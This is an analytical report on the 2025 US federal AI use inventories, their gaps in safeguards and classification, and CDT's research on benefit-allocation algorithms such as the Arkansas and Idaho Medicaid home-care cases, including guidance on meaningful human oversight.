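Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. OMB's data file covers 41 agencies, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from that file. Brookings also counted 41, but Government Executive reported 56. The higher number may include agencies that had only everyday commercial software to report, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) treats as a separate category. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot.

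Government Executive also reported growth of 105%, using an older count of 1,757 uses for 2024. Measured against the later count of 2,133, growth was 69%. Even that overstates the growth in adoption. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had mainly changed what it reported, by adding research projects. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%.

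Most of these systems were not yet in regular service. Agencies listed 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots and 1,479 as not yet deployed, while 314 had already been retired. Chatbots spread faster than these counts reflect. OMB's Eric Ueland said more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. CDT was right about the direction, but the inventory total is a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI.

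**Safeguards.** Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact. More than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the information on risk that OMB required, Brookings found. AI Analytics counted the answers for all 445, including those not yet deployed:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
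| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures support CDT's claim of "gaps in practice," with two reservations. Agencies began publishing their inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline, so some had not yet finished the work. The Department of Veterans Affairs also accounts for 215 of the 445 uses, so its reporting strongly affects the totals. Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint, told FedScoop that the department had described its risk management in more detail in 2024. She thought it might still be doing the same work, but had "a lot less confidence" without the details.

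**Unclear requirements.** Agencies can avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact, and they differed greatly in how they applied the test. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses and classed two as high-impact. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact but they decided were not. Some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses around the April deadline.

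Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that had been labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 were relabeled high-impact and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them systems that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had carried neither of the earlier labels became high-impact.

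Most uses kept their status, and the reclassifications were not necessarily wrong. But as Friedler pointed out, high-impact AI usually informs a person, which makes it hard to say whether its output is a principal basis for that person's decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. OMB's 2023 draft, with its looser test of "a basis," was closer to her version.

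The evidence on resources is indirect, because job listings do not show how many experts left or stayed. In 2024, agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills. In April 2026, Brookings reported finding only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Brookings also cites reported departures and cuts at the government's technology teams.

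The Administration for Children and Families reported two AI tools that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs. Such uses, like GSA's contract terms, show that ideological pressure influenced what agencies did with AI, but not that it weakened the safeguards on other systems.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO convened 12 privacy experts and compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges they identified. The guidance addressed two, the need for staff skills and the ability to expand AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight. OMB also had not specified which known privacy risks agencies should consider, such as a system revealing personal information from the data behind it. GAO recommended further guidance or more information sharing between agencies, and OMB did not comment on the draft. These findings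 support CDT's complaint about unclear requirements more directly than the inventories do, but they concern OMB's guidance rather than any agency's conduct.

A second study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), covered 13 purchases at departments including Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, key agencies were not systematically recording what they learned, so other buyers could not easily reuse good contract terms or tests. This plausibly wastes money, though a review of 13 purchases cannot show how much.

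GAO also found that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agency released its first inventory in March 2026. This failure began well before M-25-21, so the change of policy cannot have caused it.

The largest remaining gap in the evidence on CDT's original concern is DOGE's use of AI. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes that AI used to hire, discipline or dismiss federal employees is high-impact, so on paper the memo would cover a system that was a principal basis for choosing whom to lay off. But Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through DOGE.

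## CDT's research on AI in public benefits and services

Federal inventories do not measure harm to people. CDT's evidence of such harm comes mostly from the states, which run programs such as Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes or disabilities.

### Algorithms that decide home care

*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) examines ten years of lawsuits over algorithms in public benefits and draws on interviews with lawyers and plaintiffs. It focuses on Medicaid programs that pay for help at home with tasks such as eating and dressing, so that disabled people do not have to live in institutions. The federal government lets each state choose how to measure need, and by 2016 about 28 states used off-the-shelf assessment tools.

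Idaho built its own budget tool. An assessor scored how much help a person needed and entered the scores, and the tool calculated a budget for the person's care. Program managers could raise it only if "health and safety," which the state never defined, required more. The annual budget of Larkin Seiler, an engineering firm employee with cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. A lawsuit on behalf of more than 4,000 people revealed that Idaho had started with 3,512 records and built the tool from the 733 it considered complete and reliable. The state also knew that the tool needed yearly updates but did not make them. In 2016 a federal judge found the results so unreliable that they violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away.

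Due process was the most successful of the four arguments that Brown and colleagues describe. It gives people a right to notice, reasons, a fair hearing and written standards they can check a decision against. A court in West Virginia objected that the state had kept its formula's factors and weights secret, so people could not challenge the budgets the formula produced. But courts disagreed about how much a notice must contain. In Idaho and West Virginia, the state had to explain a cut but did not have to mention the algorithm, while a federal court in Arkansas required the notice to mention it.

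Plaintiffs also argued that a state changing its formula must first consult the public, as it would for any new rule. A third argument relied on the Americans with Disabilities Act, under which states must not isolate disabled people in institutions without good reason. This argument had produced no clear win by 2020. Courts in Idaho and Oregon had put the claims on hold, and a Florida court had rejected one because nobody had yet lost benefits. Finally, plaintiffs argued that a vendor's trade secrets should not stop people from seeing how the state had judged them. The Idaho court accepted this in part and let people see the relevant parts of the assessment booklet under a protective order.

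Lawsuits are a good source on how these systems fail because courts can force a state to hand over its data and formulas. But tools that work well rarely end up in court, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often the systems fail.

### How Arkansas cut care hours

Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant in Arkansas and decided how many hours of care the state would pay for. The nurse originally asked about 30 questions, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who later sued. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280. The weekly limit was 56 hours in the program for younger disabled adults and, in practice, 48 hours in the program for older people.

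In January 2016 the state merged the two programs into ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions but no longer set the hours. An algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Most people could now get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

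Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week of paid care from his parents. The algorithm cut this by 43%, to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. His family began to consider a nursing home.

A state review in May 2016 found that about 4,000 people, 47% of those in the program, had lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas said the state had released no figures on the size of the cuts. The plaintiffs alleged a 43% cut in their own hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Brown and colleagues mistakenly reported that figure as the average cut in Arkansas, and their example, a fall from 8 hours a day to 5.5, is a 31% cut.

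The lawsuits exposed several errors. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered hundreds of people's hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas reported that the state admitted losing the data behind the hours for each group. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could.

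Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the state from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. On May 14, 2018, Griffen ruled that the state had not told the public about the nature and significance of the new method when it proposed the rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. He barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

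Griffen did not rule on whether the algorithm was accurate or fair, so the state could bring the algorithm back by following the right procedure. The state issued an emergency rule within days. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, a decision the state Supreme Court later overturned by 5 to 2. Meanwhile, the department held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018.

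The state switched to another assessment method in January 2019. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' side, the state then found about 30% of the people in the program ineligible for any care, and many of them lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit over these cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

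The federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. State officials also defended the change by saying that the nurses' discretion invited favoritism and that many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favoritism.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, defended it in a news story excerpted in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. He argued that research supports this way of allocating limited care, and that people do not need to understand a formula for it to serve them well. But he called the way Arkansas introduced it "really stupid." He recommends that states protect existing recipients or change their care gradually, and give staff some room to adjust the results.

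Brown and colleagues advised states to treat the choice of an algorithm as a policy decision rather than an ordinary purchase. They recommended that states consult the public first, write contracts that let them examine the tool and disclose how it works, audit it regularly, and let people appeal before a benefit cut takes effect. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) cited their report when it urged a committee in Washington State to hold a hearing on a bill to regulate government algorithms.

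### *Rethinking the Loop* and the meaning of oversight

Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the Arkansas case, later worked with CDT on how agencies should supervise such systems. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) presents guidance from CDT and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project that supports advocates fighting benefit cuts made through technology.

They drew on published research, their own experience and a workshop of advocates, government officials, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits. They do not say how many people attended, how they chose the participants or what the participants disagreed about. The workshop may well have improved the advice, but it isn't evidence of how widely officials or recipients support that advice. Nobody tested the recommendations in a working agency.

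Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban use "human oversight" to mean that the people responsible for a system have real power to monitor it, change it, suspend it or end its use. This oversight starts with deciding whether to use AI at all. They prefer this definition to a narrower one that covers only individual decisions, where a caseworker approves or rejects the system's answer, uses it as one piece of evidence, or supplies information and lets the system decide.

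They also define AI broadly enough to include software that only applies fixed rules. OMB's definition in M-24-10 excluded such software, so the 2024 safeguards probably would not have covered the Arkansas algorithm even if a federal agency had run it.

Agencies say they adopt these systems to ration scarce care or cut costs, spare staff from data entry, answer questions outside office hours, catch fraud, evaluate programs, and decide cases faster and more consistently. These stated reasons can be incomplete. Brown and colleagues point out that Indiana's welfare agency presented automation as a way to reduce fraud and waste, while the governor said he wanted far fewer people on welfare.

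The failures that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe go beyond wrong calculations:

- Facial recognition checks like those Givens described in 2023 often work less well on darker skin, so more of these applicants fail.
- Linking databases can spread errors from one program to another, and gives hackers more to steal.
- A chatbot that gives wrong advice can lead an honest applicant to make a mistake that looks like fraud.
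- Software is poor at judging whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive.
- Few people can afford an expert to examine a system, even if they learn that AI played a part in the decision.

The law requires only limited human involvement. Colorado requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Connecticut's consumer privacy law lets people opt out of some fully automated decisions. For benefits in general, due process entitles people to a hearing before a human officer, though Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say agencies often fail to meet due process requirements when they use algorithms.

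### Why a final sign-off can fail

People tend to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence suggests it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. According to the studies that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban review, people struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy even after training, and follow its advice more readily when it matches a racial stereotype. They can also miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In one study, a wrong answer influenced people less if they saw it after making their own judgment. An agency could apply this finding cheaply by having caseworkers record their own judgment before the software displays its recommendation.

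A caseworker who had to approve 200 software recommendations in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to read a medical file. If managers also rewarded speed, the caseworker would have a reason to agree with the software, because disagreeing takes longer.

**Lack of authority.** Arkansas nurses met each person and asked hundreds of questions, but could not change the hours of care the algorithm set. In Idaho, people could appeal to an official, but the ACLU's Richard Eppink told The Markup that officials would say questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise." An algorithm can also replace the older standards for a decision, which leaves a hearing officer with no other standard to apply.

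Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban state in their introduction that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but they later report that a person who consults an algorithm does not necessarily decide better than one who works alone. They also acknowledge that existing research has not settled which techniques suit benefits programs or what training staff need. The evidence for the weaknesses of the final sign-off is therefore stronger than the evidence for the value of the broader oversight they propose instead.

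### Oversight from design to daily use

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want recipients and their advocates, agency staff, and developers involved at every stage. The Arkansas case shows the kinds of errors this might have caught.

| Stage | What they recommend | What happened in Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Ask recipients and staff how the program works now, and whether AI suits the problem | The public notice did not explain the new method |
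| Buying | Involve policy, technical and frontline staff, and recipients | Senior officials could not explain the algorithm |
| Building and testing | Test the system and train staff | The vendor mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes |
| Before launch | Seek views on the finished product before formal approval | Nurses lost their discretion when the system started |
| Daily use | Track results for different groups, correct errors at their source, and be ready to return to a human process | The state did not regularly count who had lost hours, and said it could not return to nurses' discretion |

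Under this plan, recipients would have the formal power to veto a system, or at least to demand information from the agency and its contractors. The agency would pay them for their work without counting the money against their benefits, and provide translation and technical help. Ordinary public comment comes too late, because the agency has usually settled its plans by then.

Caseworkers would see the original information about a person alongside the system's conclusion, the factors behind it, and its known weaknesses. Senior staff would watch for patterns. If caseworkers suddenly stopped overruling the software, for example, managers would investigate whether it had improved or people had stopped checking.

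The agency would also publish a plain-language inventory of its AI systems in every language the community speaks. The inventory would list each system's known risks and biases and the factors and scores it uses. CDT's 2024 advice to OMB was similar, but this version is more useful to someone contesting a decision.

### Whether agencies can afford it

All of this takes staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that at a conference on October 21, Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager at the Agriculture Department, rejected the idea of keeping a human in the loop, saying, "We just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

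Rojas was talking about AI agents on the department's computer networks, not decisions on food assistance. He would give the agents minimal privileges and let them run without human oversight only on networks that the department had analyzed and isolated. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark does not show that the department has stopped reviewing benefit decisions, but a benefits office that has lost staff has the same problem.

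Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Rojas that oversight is expensive but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect its cost to offset some of the savings from AI, and say that an agency without enough people for long-term oversight should be extremely cautious about adopting AI. That is good advice for an agency whose current process works, but it is less helpful to one that already has too few people to handle its applications, because its applicants are already waiting.

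Stopping a system can also cause delays, as it did in Arkansas. By the time Griffen lifted his ban, the state had almost 2,400 applications waiting and more than 2,800 people overdue for an assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban said the department could have let nurses set the hours again. The department argued that its federal agreement required the algorithm, but the state's chief justice noted in a dissent that the department had not shown it had asked federal officials about alternatives.

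The case for automation is strongest for work such as scanning documents, entering data and confirming that someone qualifies. An agency could automate much of this and reserve its caseworkers for denials and cuts, where a mistake does the most harm. *Rethinking the Loop* makes two recommendations that would fit this plan. It recommends that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favor when they cannot review decisions in time, which would protect eligible people from delays but also mean paying some who did not qualify. It also recommends fixing repeated errors at their source. If a system regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours, one correction by senior staff can save caseworkers from overruling it hundreds of times.

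Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban do not estimate what their full program would cost or say which parts an agency should keep if it can afford only some. They do point out that failures are expensive, and put Michigan's liability over its unemployment fraud system at $75 million. But Arkansas paid a settlement of only $460,000, or about $42 for each of the roughly 11,000 people in ARChoices, which is unlikely to deter a state from cutting corners.

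The larger financial risk for Arkansas was that the cuts would push people out of their homes and into institutions. The state estimated the average total cost of serving someone in ARChoices at $18,170, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. Each person who moved would therefore have cost Medicaid about $32,000 more.
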